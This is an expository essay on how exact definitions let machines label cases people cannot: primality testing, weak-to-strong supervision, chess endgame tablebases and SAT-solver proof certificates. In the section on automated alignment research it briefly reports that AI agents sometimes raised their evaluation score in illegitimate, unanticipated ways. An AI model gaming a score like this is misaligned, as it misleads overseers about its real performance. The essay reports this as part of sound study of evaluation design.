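# How formal definitions let machines label cases that humans cannot, and how far this reaches honesty and harm

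## Knowing a definition and being able to apply it

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself. A child can learn this definition in a few minutes and use it correctly on 7, 15 or 29. Nobody can apply it by hand to a number 300 digits long, but a laptop can label such a number prime or not prime in a fraction of a second. Many other concepts are like this. A chess player knows what a won position is but cannot recognise every one, and a programmer who knows what a sorting routine should do can still miss the input on which it fails. When people have defined a concept exactly, machines can often label cases that people cannot. How far this extends matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because two of the concepts it relies on most, honesty and harm, have no agreed exact definition.

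Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena point out in *PRIMES is in P* (2004) that the definition of a prime already gives a way to test a number n, which is to try dividing it by smaller numbers. The search can stop at √n, since two factors both larger than √n would multiply to more than n. For a 300-digit number, this method, called trial division, still requires trying up to 10^150 candidates. A machine making a billion billion divisions a second would need about 10^132 seconds, and the universe is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Dividing only by primes cuts the work by a factor of about 345, which still leaves the method far too slow.

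Fast tests instead check properties that every prime has, which a computer can do without finding a divisor. If n is prime and does not divide a, then a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by n. Computing that remainder takes about a thousand squarings for a 300-digit n, and any other result proves n composite. Some composites also pass this test. The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every base a that shares no factor with it, and there are infinitely many numbers like it. The Miller–Rabin test addresses this by also checking the steps that lead to the remainder 1. It writes n−1 as an odd number d times a power of 2, computes the remainder of a^d, and then squares repeatedly. When n is prime, only the remainders 1 and n−1 have squares that leave remainder 1. For 561 and base 2, the successive remainders are 263, 166, 67 and 1. The square of 67 leaves remainder 1, but 67 is neither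 1 nor 560, so 561 is composite.

So the test can be wrong only when it labels a number "prime". *On a Modification of the Agrawal-Biswas Primality Test* (2018) gives the standard bound, which is that an odd composite passes for a random base with probability at most 1/4. Forty independent bases bring this below one in 10^24. The chance that a number that passed is composite also depends on how common primes are. By the prime number theorem, which Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) explains, about one odd number in 345 is prime at this size. After a single base, the bound alone would allow up to 86 composites for every prime among the numbers that pass. After forty bases, fewer than one in 10^21 of the numbers that pass would be composite.

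Full certainty takes more computing time. Agrawal and colleagues found a method that never errs and whose running time grows only as a power of the number of digits. An older method, Miller's test, tries every base below 2(ln n)², which is about 950,000 bases for a 300-digit number. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, a number that passes for every base is prime (PrimePages, *Miller's test*). That hypothesis, a statement about how evenly the primes spread, was open until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) documents the machine checks that the proof passed. The proof changed none of the labels that Miller's test had produced, but it removed the condition from the label "prime". According to Key Material,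 this has no practical consequence for cryptography, which uses large primes every day.

Working software had long used primality tests that fall short of proof. In February 2026, a user of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large integers, asked for access to its Miller–Rabin function to build Miller's test. Bodrato (2026), in *Miller-Rabin prime test*, declined, explaining that the function, despite its name, runs a combination of tests called BPSW. People trust BPSW because no known composite passes it.

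### Grasping, labelling and understanding

Grasping a definition means knowing what would settle whether it applies to a case. An instance is one particular case, such as a number or a statement by a model, and labeling it means saying whether the concept applies. Understanding why a label is right goes further and means being able to follow the reasons for it.

A child who understands the definition of a prime can label small numbers. Numbers with 300 digits are outside the child's unaided reach, which is the set of instances a person can label correctly without a mechanical procedure. A clerk who had never heard of primes could do better on these numbers by following written instructions for the Miller–Rabin test, given a few centuries to do the arithmetic, but wouldn't understand what the labels meant.

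The reasons for some labels are much easier to understand than the reasons for others, even when the labels are equally certain. Anyone who sees 561 written as 3 × 11 × 17 can see why it is composite. The remainders 263, 166, 67 and 1 also prove that it is composite, but a reader needs to know the theorem about squares to see why.

Alpöge's proof is an extreme case because the label "theorem" was secure before anyone could explain it. The proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step, and several independently written checkers accepted it within days. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about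 76,000 lines. Rubinstein had meanwhile begun a guide for human readers. The second version of the guide ran to 265 pages and still took thirteen intermediate statements as given.

Somebody who only needs the verdict can do without an explanation, unless the label is surprising. A surprising label may be a discovery, or it may come from a mistake in writing down the definition, and it is hard to tell which without some understanding of how the label came about.

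### Four conditions for mechanical labelling

A formal definition is written in language so exact that deciding whether it covers a given instance takes no judgement. Mechanical labelling, which means producing labels by a fixed procedure without human judgement about the single case, needs four things.

1. The definition has to be exact. Is 1,250 a round number? Everyone knows roughly what the phrase means. A program could count the zeros at the end, but its author would have to pick the cut-off, and the labels would then record the author's choice.

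2. Somebody has to be able to encode the instance, that is, to translate the real case into the symbols that the definition is about. Take the question whether the number of people alive at this moment is prime. The test itself would take well under a second, but nobody can supply the digits. A count accurate to one part in a billion could still be off by eight people, and an error of one turns any prime above 3 into a composite.

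3. There has to be a feasible procedure, or else a certificate: extra data that comes with the label and lets a simpler program, the checker, confirm it. Suppose the question is whether a certain 1,000-digit number has a prime factor ending in 7. If the number is the product of two random 500-digit primes, no published method would finish in any useful time. A person who happens to hold the two primes can hand them over, and then the checker has only to test them and multiply. (For some exact questions, such as whether an arbitrary program ever halts, no procedure settles every instance.)

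4. The formal definition has to pick out the same instances as the concept people meant, a property that goes here by the name of fidelity. Popular accounts often define primes as the numbers divisible only by 1 and themselves. A program that followed this to the letter would label 1 prime without a single slip in its arithmetic, and numbers would no longer have a unique factorisation into primes.

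The fourth condition matters just as much at the other end of the scale. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of the file, but people had to read the theorem statements to check that the claim is the Riemann Hypothesis. Lean cannot confirm that, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* noted when the proof was released. Rubinstein printed all five statements and explained why they express the hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a mechanical match between them and a separately published formulation. Given that match, the five statements are faithful if the other formulation is, and mathematicians had already vetted it.

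A wrong encoding or an unfaithful definition is harder to notice than the lack of a feasible procedure. Without a feasible procedure, the program never finishes and the label is obviously missing, but the other two failures produce labels that look exactly like good ones.

### Labels for systems that outperform their supervisors

AI developers need labels both to train a system and to test it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training assistants, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The developers then train the assistant to score well with the reward model. All of this assumes that people can tell which answer is better. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human raters could not reliably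 tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

Their experiments at OpenAI replaced the overmatched human with a small model. They first trained the small model on correct labels and let it label fresh examples, with whatever errors it made. Then they trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. As a ceiling, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

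PGR = (student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor, errors included, would score 0.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margins varied widely. On language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. The strongest student recovered only about 25% when trained by the weakest supervisor. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's label, raised this to nearly 80%. In chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the pair was closely matched. Results were worst in reward modelling, the task closest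 to how companies train assistants, where students recovered roughly 10%. Burns and colleagues took the results as encouraging and also as evidence that human feedback alone would scale poorly to superhuman models, and both readings seem fair.

Theoretical work has since identified some of the reasons. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. It also advises against training the student for too long, because the student then fits the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had suspected that weak labels mostly draw out what the strong model has already learned, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops that idea mathematically for two-layer networks.

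The larger change came from automating the research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days on the problem with small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days and about $18,000, Claude agents reached 0.97, almost the whole gap, on one chat dataset. The gain vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Anthropic says the agents succeeded on an "outcome-gradable" problem, where a score shows whether an idea worked, and reports that they sometimes raised the score in illegitimate ways that nobody had anticipated. It now sees designing evaluations as the main bottleneck.

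Calculating PGR requires correct labels, both to set the ceiling and to mark the student's answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there will be no such labels for tasks humans cannot evaluate. They also found that stopping training at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct labels, so they rightly refused to count this as a method.

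The paper's own reference labels came from 22 existing language datasets, human comparisons of ChatGPT answers, and puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with its sequence of best moves. In the ChatGPT comparisons, "correct" means only that the raters preferred an answer, so those labels could never be used to find the raters' mistakes. The rules of chess define exactly what a winning move is, so reference labels for chess can go beyond what people can see. Lichess gets its puzzles by running a chess engine over its users' games. The engine plays far better than any human, though its evaluation of a position is still usually an estimate.

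## Endgame tablebases

An endgame tablebase is a database that covers every legal arrangement of a given set of chess pieces and gives the result of perfect play by both sides from each position. For positions with few enough pieces, it replaces the engine's estimate with an exact result. Piece counts include kings and pawns, so king and queen against king is a three-piece ending.

A player has a won position if they can force checkmate whatever the opponent does. Checking this directly means following every reply to every move, sometimes for hundreds of moves. Tablebase programs instead start from positions where the game is over and work backwards, a method called retrograde analysis.

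### Working backwards from the end

Consider a game with only six positions, in which two players take turns. A player who has to move in A has lost. The other positions allow these moves:

| Position | Possible moves |
|---|---|
| B | to A |
| C | to B |
| D | to C or E |
| E | to D or F |
| F | to E |

Labels describe the prospects of the player about to move. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a position where the opponent loses. It is a loss if every move leads to a position where the opponent wins. The labels follow in this order:

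1. A is a loss in 0 moves, by the rules of the game.
2. B has a move to A, where the opponent has lost, so B is a win in 1.
3. C's only move goes to B, where the opponent wins, so C is a loss in 2.
4. D has a move to C, where the opponent loses, so D is a win in 3. D's other move doesn't matter, because one good move is enough.
5. E has a move to D, where the opponent wins, and a move to F, which has no label yet. E would be a win if F were a loss, and a loss if F were a win. But F's only move goes back to E, so F has to wait for E as well. Another pass adds nothing, and the procedure stops.

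E and F are draws. The player in E can always move to F, and the player in F has to move back to E. The cycle ends only if the player in E blunders by moving to D. The same argument covers every unlabelled position in any game where endless play counts as a draw. Such a position has no move to a loss for the opponent, or it would have been labelled a win. It has at least one move to another unlabelled position, or it would have been labelled a loss. The player to move can therefore always stay among the unlabelled positions, so neither side can force a win.

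A program that labels chess positions has to handle stalemate, captures and promotions. In stalemate a player has no legal move but is not in check, and the rules make this a draw. A program that didn't check for stalemate would label it a loss, because "every move leads to a win for the opponent" is true when there are no moves. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the builder has to finish the smaller tables first. Promotions increase the number of tables needed. Lichess' *Op1* gives the example of rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, which requires 175 eight-piece endings to cover everything the pawns might become. Allowing promotion only to a queen would reduce this to 8, but some labels would be wrong, because in a few positions the right move is to promote to a lesser piece.

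### Size and the longest wins

Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free seven-piece tables, known as Syzygy, in 2018. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, reports that the tables cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes. That is about 0.35 bits per position after compression. The work took five months on two machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory.

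There are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal positions with eight pieces, roughly 90 times as many as with seven, and nobody has labelled them all. In 2025 the physicist Marc Bourzutschky and the programmer Niklas Fiekas put tables online for a useful subset, the positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position that already has a label. Every other move leads to another position with a facing pair, so a program can solve this subset without solving the rest of the eight-piece endings. The restriction also reduces the work, because a facing pair can stand in only 120 ways, compared with 2,256 for two pawns placed freely.

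These partial tables hold about 5.0 × 10^14 positions in 69 terabytes. They cover 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but Lichess found that they cover about half of the eight-piece endings in real games, because every game starts with eight facing pairs of pawns and at least one pair often survives.

The longest known forced win occurs with eight pieces and takes 584 moves to reach the first winning capture, promotion or checkmate, a measure called depth to conversion. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) describes the position, in which one side has two bishops on squares of the same colour, an arrangement possible only through promotion. By the same measure, the record is 517 moves for seven pieces and 243 for six.

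The longest forced win with seven pieces takes 549 moves when counted to checkmate, but some of those moves only add length. White promotes a pawn to a knight after only six moves, and the hard part begins in the resulting ending. For this reason, Bourzutschky prefers depth to conversion, which counts moves only until a capture or promotion.

The length of the longest known win had roughly doubled with each added piece, so people expected eight-piece wins of a thousand moves. When his record stood at 400 moves, Bourzutschky suggested that a crowded board offers more captures, which shorten the winning lines (quoted by Rocky64 in *Eight-piece tablebases*). The later record of 584 moves fits this explanation less well, but it is still far from double the seven-piece record.

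### Verdicts that experts could not turn into rules

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defence for a knight against two bishops. For more than a century, endgame theorists believed that the knight could draw by reaching it. In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed the whole ending and found that the bishops generally win, even against the Kling and Horwitz defence, though they may need 66 moves. A computation of queen against two bishops soon followed, and it showed wins of up to 71 moves in an ending that had been listed in textbooks as a draw.

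Tablebases have also refuted individual pieces of analysis. The endgame scholar John Roycroft composed a study, an artificial position with a set task, in which White was supposed to draw by promoting a pawn to a knight. Chess for All Ages' *Tablebase 1* (2009) reports that the final position is a win for Black in 94 moves. Tablebases support some other human conclusions. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, Garry Kasparov had only one drawing move, a bishop retreat into the corner. It took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and the partial eight-piece tables agree.

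Thompson's tables let an expert look up the result of any position in the bishops-against-knight ending. The AI researcher Donald Michie and his colleagues wanted to know whether a person could learn the ending this way. Roycroft studied it at length and then took a test. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) report that he achieved "at least partial mastery" but could not master the entire ending. He did find some structure, and divided one long winning line into five phases.

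The researchers then moved to queen against two bishops, which they expected to be harder. They sent thirteen grandmasters a winning line of maximum length and asked them to describe its main phases. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had awed the other ten. Grandmasters also have other reasons to ignore a questionnaire, so Roycroft's result is better evidence.

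A program called CIGOL was meant to extract concepts from raw positions, but it started with the much easier task of deciding which placements of king and rook against king are illegal. After two examples in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other, it proposed a false rule, which the user rejected. It then invented a relation linking 4 with 5 and 5 with 6, which the user named "adjacent". This worked because anyone who plays chess can judge whether a position is legal. No human could have judged the program's proposals for queen against two bishops. Versions that accepted every proposal automatically usually accepted false rules too.

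ChessBase (2022) shows an eight-piece ending in which White needs 273 moves to reach a clearly winning position. White's king spends 129 moves walking around the pawns and down the board, then goes all the way back. A player with access to the tables can look up each correct move and a reliable label for each position, but this doesn't give the player a plan to use without the tables.

### The fifty-move rule

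Either player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty consecutive moves without a capture or a pawn move. A tablebase that ignores this rule will label some positions as wins even though the defender can draw them in an ordinary game. Players call these positions "cursed wins".

Roycroft's study shows how much the choice of definition matters. In the final position Black has a bishop and knight against a knight. A bishop and knight can checkmate a bare king in at most 33 moves. If the shortest win takes 94 moves, Black needs at least 61 to capture the knight, and White could claim a draw under the fifty-move rule before then. Composers ignore that rule by convention, so the tablebase still refutes the study, but White's position would have been a draw in a tournament game.

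The fifty-move rule has changed in response to analysis. FIDE, the international chess federation, had long allowed extra moves in a few endings where analysts had found wins that needed them. In 1984 its rules allowed 100 moves in three types of ending. Thompson's computations revealed more such endings, and in the late 1980s FIDE changed the exceptions to 75 moves in six types, including two bishops against knight and queen against two bishops. Computers kept finding wins that needed even more moves, and in 1992 FIDE returned to fifty moves for every ending.

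The International Correspondence Chess Federation lets players claim a win from the seven-piece tables without regard to the fifty-move rule. The same position can therefore be a win in a correspondence game and a draw in an over-the-board tournament. Both labels are correct, because the rules of a game are a stipulated definition, which is binding because people adopted it and does not have to match earlier usage. Players and officials have to decide how long a win may take, even though a computer can calculate how long it does take.

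The fifty-move rule also affects how positions are encoded. At the 2024 World Rapid Championship, Hikaru Nakamura was one move from checkmating Alexander Donchenko when Donchenko claimed a draw. The arbiter counted exactly fifty moves since the last capture or pawn move and granted the claim. A diagram of the board would have shown a win for Nakamura, because diagrams leave out the move count.

Builders account for the fifty-move rule by choosing which distance to store. The Syzygy tables give the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move, which a player needs to stay within the limit. Builders calculate these distances as if the fifty-move count starts at zero. The partial eight-piece tables give depth to conversion instead, so Lichess warns users when the fifty-move rule might change the result.

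Castling raises a similar problem because it depends on whether the king and rook have moved. Tablebases assume that castling is no longer possible, which is almost always true in real endgames but not in composed ones. Erik Pogosyants composed a study whose main line ends with checkmate by castling. A tablebase found another win in 33 moves but could not include his solution.

### Chess engines measured against perfect play

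Tablebases are a good standard for judging players because their labels do not come from those players. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), for example, used six-piece tablebases to find human errors in databases of millions of recorded games.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, applied the same idea to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Leela's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores the consequences. The researchers tested Leela on nine types of three- and four-piece ending, using every position where a wrong move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

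They compared an early network, barely past random play, with a strong one. Added up over the 20.6 million four-piece positions, their counts give these error rates:

| Network | Without search | With 400 search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The strong network with search made no mistakes with three pieces and 714 with four, about one in 29,000 positions. Some of these errors persisted through many search steps. In one position, two king moves won, but Leela chose a third that only drew, and it needed about 12,000 search steps to change its choice. In another, the network chose the winning pawn move without search, but searches of up to 1,600 steps led it to switch to a king move that did not win.

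*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) added Stockfish, the other leading engine, and a 1% sample of positions from six five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish erred in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawing ones, while Leela erred in 1.32% and 1.07%. The researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850. In Stockfish, that setting is meant to weaken play, so its error rates may be too high. Both engines made far fewer mistakes on the four sets of positions where the researchers added a short search.

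Some odd weaknesses don't show up in the averages. Stockfish's network made few mistakes with queen and rook against a lone pawn, but 87% of them came when the pawn was under attack, where human players usually take it.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found the same gap when it compared AlphaZero with exact solutions of Connect Four and of Chomp, in which players take turns biting squares from a chocolate bar and try to avoid the poisoned one. Adding another training signal brought play substantially closer to the exact solutions, especially in Chomp, so the standard way of learning from self-play is a plausible cause of the remaining errors.

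These error rates don't carry over to the middlegame, where there are no exact labels to count errors against. An example from ChessBase suggests how far an engine's evaluation can be from the true result even with eight pieces. In a 1998 youth championship game, Black had a forced checkmate in 370 moves. A strong engine with six-piece tables found the only winning first move within a minute, but rated Black's position only slightly better.

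Marking moves one at a time also misses some failures. An engine that shuffles its king back and forth in a won position may never change the result of perfect play, so none of its moves counts as a mistake, yet it never wins. Haque and colleagues did not study how often Leela would draw by the fifty-move rule in this way, leaving that question for later work.

### Checking the tables

A bug in a tablebase generator could produce wrong labels that no player would notice. The obvious check, comparing each label with the labels of the positions one move away, is not enough on its own.

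Suppose a faulty program had labelled E a win and F a loss in the six-position game. E has a move to F, where the opponent supposedly loses, so E's label passes. F's only move goes to E, where the opponent supposedly wins, so F's label passes too. Each label depends on the other, and neither can be traced back to a finished game.

The stored distances reveal the mistake. If F is a loss in n moves, E must be a win in n − 1, but then F must be a loss in n − 2, which is a contradiction. When the distances are consistent everywhere, each win or loss leads through ever smaller distances to a position where the game is over. The distances are therefore a certificate for the labels, which a checker can verify using only the rules of the game and comparisons between neighbouring positions.

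But the checker may have the rules wrong. If it shares the generator's code for finding legal moves, and that code omits promotion to a knight, the faulty table will pass. Michie and Hayes-Michie wrote that the only known way to validate such a database was to build a second one from scratch and compare the two. They set out to do this for queen against two bishops. Storage was a problem because Thompson's table for that ending took up 118 megabytes and their new disk held 330. Moving their existing chess software to a new computer then produced discrepancies that took five months to fix, partly because the two machines stored bytes in a different order. Such a mismatch can make a program read the wrong entry even when the table's labels are correct.

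Larger tables have had some of this independent checking. Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval announced the 517-move win in 2006, twelve years before the Syzygy tables were complete. The longest line in those tables, according to revoof, is 1,034 half-moves, or 517 moves. Agreement between separate programs makes a programming error much less likely, though two programmers can still misread a rule in the same way.

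### Why enumeration stops at about eight pieces

ChessBase expected a full eight-piece set to take more than 700 terabytes, while a contributor to the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* estimated 1 to 2 petabytes. That much storage would fit in a room. Computing the tables is harder than storing them, since there are 4,795 combinations of pieces and pawns, and solving one can take days on a workstation with 1.5 terabytes of memory. The forum contributor thought all the eight-piece tables would be built eventually but was less sure about nine. Lichess does not expect the full eight-piece set soon.

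If a ninth piece again multiplied the storage by about 90, the tables would need on the order of 100 petabytes to cover positions with nine pieces, whereas a game of chess starts with 32.

Restricting the positions helps a little. Bourzutschky and Fiekas have solved some nine-piece endings with two pairs of facing pawns, where any capture leads into their eight-piece tables. One of these endings, a win for White, arose in a 2012 game between Magnus Carlsen and Levon Aronian, and both players made mistakes. Most positions lack this structure. Labelling them exactly would take a method that proves the result without enumerating every case, as solvers do for other kinds of problem.

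## Solvers and the certificates they produce

A tablebase program has to visit every position it labels. A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, can rule out an enormous number of cases at once by finding a contradiction they all share. It can also record its steps so that a much simpler program can check the result. Mathematicians have used SAT solvers to settle questions with far more cases than any table could hold, and chip designers use them to search circuits for errors.

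### Boolean satisfiability

A SAT solver works on variables that are each either true or false. A clause is a list of variables, some of them negated, and it holds if at least one item in the list is true. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes all its clauses hold together. Here is a formula with three clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or z

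Setting x and z to true satisfies all three, whatever the value of y. A fourth clause makes the formula unsatisfiable:

4. not x or not z

With three variables, a person can confirm this by trying all eight assignments. Each additional variable doubles the number of assignments, so 100 variables have about 10^30.

"Satisfiable" is the easier label to confirm because the solver also returns an assignment, which anyone can test by going through the clauses once. In one puzzle, the goal is to find the longest sequence of +1s and −1s whose running total stays between −2 and 2, with the same limit on the running totals of every second term, every third term and so on. *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) recounts that 1,124 terms was thought to be the maximum until Konev and Lisitsa used a solver in 2014 to find a sequence of 1,160. Checking their sequence takes fewer than 10,000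 additions.

A formula is unsatisfiable if no assignment satisfies it, so a single assignment cannot confirm that it is. The certificate has to be a refutation, which derives a contradiction from the clauses.

### A refutation by resolution

The resolution rule applies when one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation. It produces a new clause with everything else from both. From "x or y" and "not y or z", for example, it gives "x or z". This is safe because y is either false, in which case x must be true, or true, in which case z must be. The four clauses above have a short refutation:

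5. Clauses 1 and 2 give "x", because y drops out.
6. Clauses 3 and 4 give "not x", because z drops out.
7. Clauses 5 and 6 give a clause with nothing in it.

A clause holds only if at least one of its items is true, so the empty clause, which has no items, never holds. But any assignment that satisfied clauses 1 to 4 would also satisfy everything derived from them, including the empty clause. So no assignment satisfies clauses 1 to 4, and steps 5 to 7 are the certificate that proves it.

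Every unsatisfiable formula has a resolution refutation, but it may be extremely long. For example, eleven pigeons obviously can't fit into ten holes with one pigeon to a hole. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that when a formula encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons do fit into n holes this way, its shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with n. Stronger kinds of derivation give short refutations of these formulas, but nobody knows of a kind of certificate that stays short for every unsatisfiable formula.

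### Clause learning and proof logs

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out which other values the clauses force. If no clause fails, it guesses again. If a clause fails, the solver traces which guesses caused the failure and adds a clause that forbids that combination.

On the four-clause formula, the solver might guess that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, and clause 2 fails. The solver learns the clause "x" and drops the guess. Now x has to be true, so clause 3 forces z to be true, and clause 4 fails. This failure doesn't depend on a guess, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

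A solver may make hundreds of guesses in a large formula before it reaches a conflict, though only a few of them cause it. If the clause it learns from the conflict contains 10 of the formula's 1,000 variables, that clause excludes 2^990 assignments in one step.

The solver's proof log lists the learned clauses in order, which in the example are "x" and the empty clause. To check a clause, the checker assumes the clause is false and follows the forced values until some clause in the formula fails. For "x", the checker sets x to false and reaches the same failure in clause 2 that the solver did. It then adds "x" to the formula and moves on to the empty clause, which needs no assumption.

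The checker's verdict doesn't depend on how the solver chose its guesses or whether the solver's code has bugs. If a bug leads the solver to add a clause without justification, the checker rejects that line. Logs in the widely used DRAT format also record which clauses the solver has discarded, so the checker can discard them too and use less memory. The format allows the solver to add some clauses that don't follow from earlier ones, provided that adding them can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. These additions make short refutations of the pigeon formulas possible.

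A checker can have bugs too, but it is small enough for researchers to write a machine-checked proof that any log it accepts refutes the formula. Proof assistants such as Lean separate untrusted search from trusted checking in the same way for mathematics in general.

### Pythagorean triples and Schur number five

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered a prize for settling whether all the natural numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither contains a triple. In 2008 Cooper and Poirel found such a division for the numbers up to 1,344, using a purpose-built program and hundreds of hours of computing.

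Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that the answer is no. The numbers up to 7,824 can be divided into two parts with no triple in either, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. There are 2^7825 ways to divide those numbers, a figure with 2,356 digits. They used one kind of solver to split the problem into many cases and a clause-learning solver to deal with each case. This took about two days on 800 processor cores.

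The division of the first 7,824 numbers fits on a few pages, but the proof for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte version from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second run with a formally verified checker. Solving the problem took 508 days of processor time. Translating the logs into a more detailed format took another 871 days and expanded them to 389 terabytes. The checker then took 2,608 days, about five times as long as solving, to confirm that all 1,000,000 cases were unsatisfiable. It took another 12 minutes to confirm that the cases covered every possibility. But the checker never needed more than 67 megabytes of memory, and it is the only part users have to trust.

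A related problem goes back to Issai Schur, who proved in the 1910s that for any number of parts there is a limit to how far one can divide the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on without putting a, b and a + b in the same part. For two parts the limit is 4, with 1 and 4 in one part and 2 and 3 in the other. A short argument shows that 5 is impossible. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the numbers 1 and 2 must go in different parts. Since 2 + 2 = 4, the number 4 must go with 1. Then 5 must go with 2, because 1 + 4 = 5, and so must 3, because 1 + 3 = 4. But 2, 3 and 5 cannot share a part, because 2 + 3 = 5.

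For five parts the limit is 160. Heule's *Schur Number Five* (2017) proves this by dividing the problem into millions of cases. The proof is more than two petabytes even after compression, and checking it with a verified checker took about 36 years of processor time. Heule argued that if a proof this large can be checked, so can any result from a SAT solver. That seems right for confirming the answer, but nobody can follow two petabytes of clauses as they can the argument for two parts.

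### Inspecting the encoding

A checker confirms that no assignment satisfies the clauses in a file. People still have to make sure that the clauses express the problem they care about, and *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* attaches this condition to its result. For Pythagorean triples the encoding is simple. Each number has a variable that is true if the number belongs to the first of the two parts. Each triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, has two clauses, one requiring at least one of its three variables to be true and the other requiring at least one to be false.

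If the encoding lacks a clause, the solver may return an assignment that breaks the real rules, but anyone can catch this by translating the assignment back and testing it. Adding a clause to an unsatisfiable formula can't make it satisfiable, so a missing clause never causes a false "unsatisfiable". A wrong clause can, and the checker will approve the refutation. Reviewers of an "unsatisfiable" verdict therefore need to look hardest for clauses that don't belong.

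A program for Schur's problem can easily leave out the clauses for cases where a and b are equal, such as those that keep 1 and 2 in different parts. Without them, it would solve a variant called the weak Schur problem, which considers only sums of two different numbers and whose limit for five parts is at least 196. Given the numbers up to 161, the program would find a division into five parts, but a direct test would show some number in the same part as its double.

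Some encodings deliberately include extra clauses. Swapping the two parts of a valid division gives another valid division, so an encoder can halve the search by adding a clause that puts one chosen number in the first part. The original problem doesn't imply this clause, so the encoder has to justify it separately.

An encoding can be proved correct. One common method, the Tseitin encoding, uses extra variables to break long clauses into short ones. For an expression "a or b", it introduces a variable z and three clauses, "not a or z", "not b or z" and "a or b or not z", which make z true exactly when a or b is true. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, prove that the new formula has exactly as many solutions as the original. The values of the original variables determine all the extra ones, and the extended assignment satisfies the new formula if and only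 if the original assignment satisfied the old one. The proof covers every formula, so nobody has to repeat it for each use.

Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues went further for the Pythagorean triples problem. They stated the problem in the proof assistant Coq, defined its encoding as a formula there, and proved that its solutions correspond to the formula's satisfying assignments. They also justified the clauses that exploit symmetry. A reader then only has to check that the Coq statement expresses the problem. When the clauses describe a timetable, a circuit or what an AI agent may do, somebody also has to check that the description is accurate.

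### When no label comes back

A solver that runs out of time or memory returns "unknown". Solvers are often very fast in practice but take exponential time on some practical instances, according to lecture notes from MIT. A problem's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. *Schur Number Five* predicts that the weak Schur problem for five parts will probably be much harder than the ordinary one, partly because its encoding lacks the two-item clauses that come from sums such as 1 + 1 = 2. Computing the sixth Schur number may never be feasible. In principle, though, a solver with enough time could label any formula, because the number of assignments is finite.

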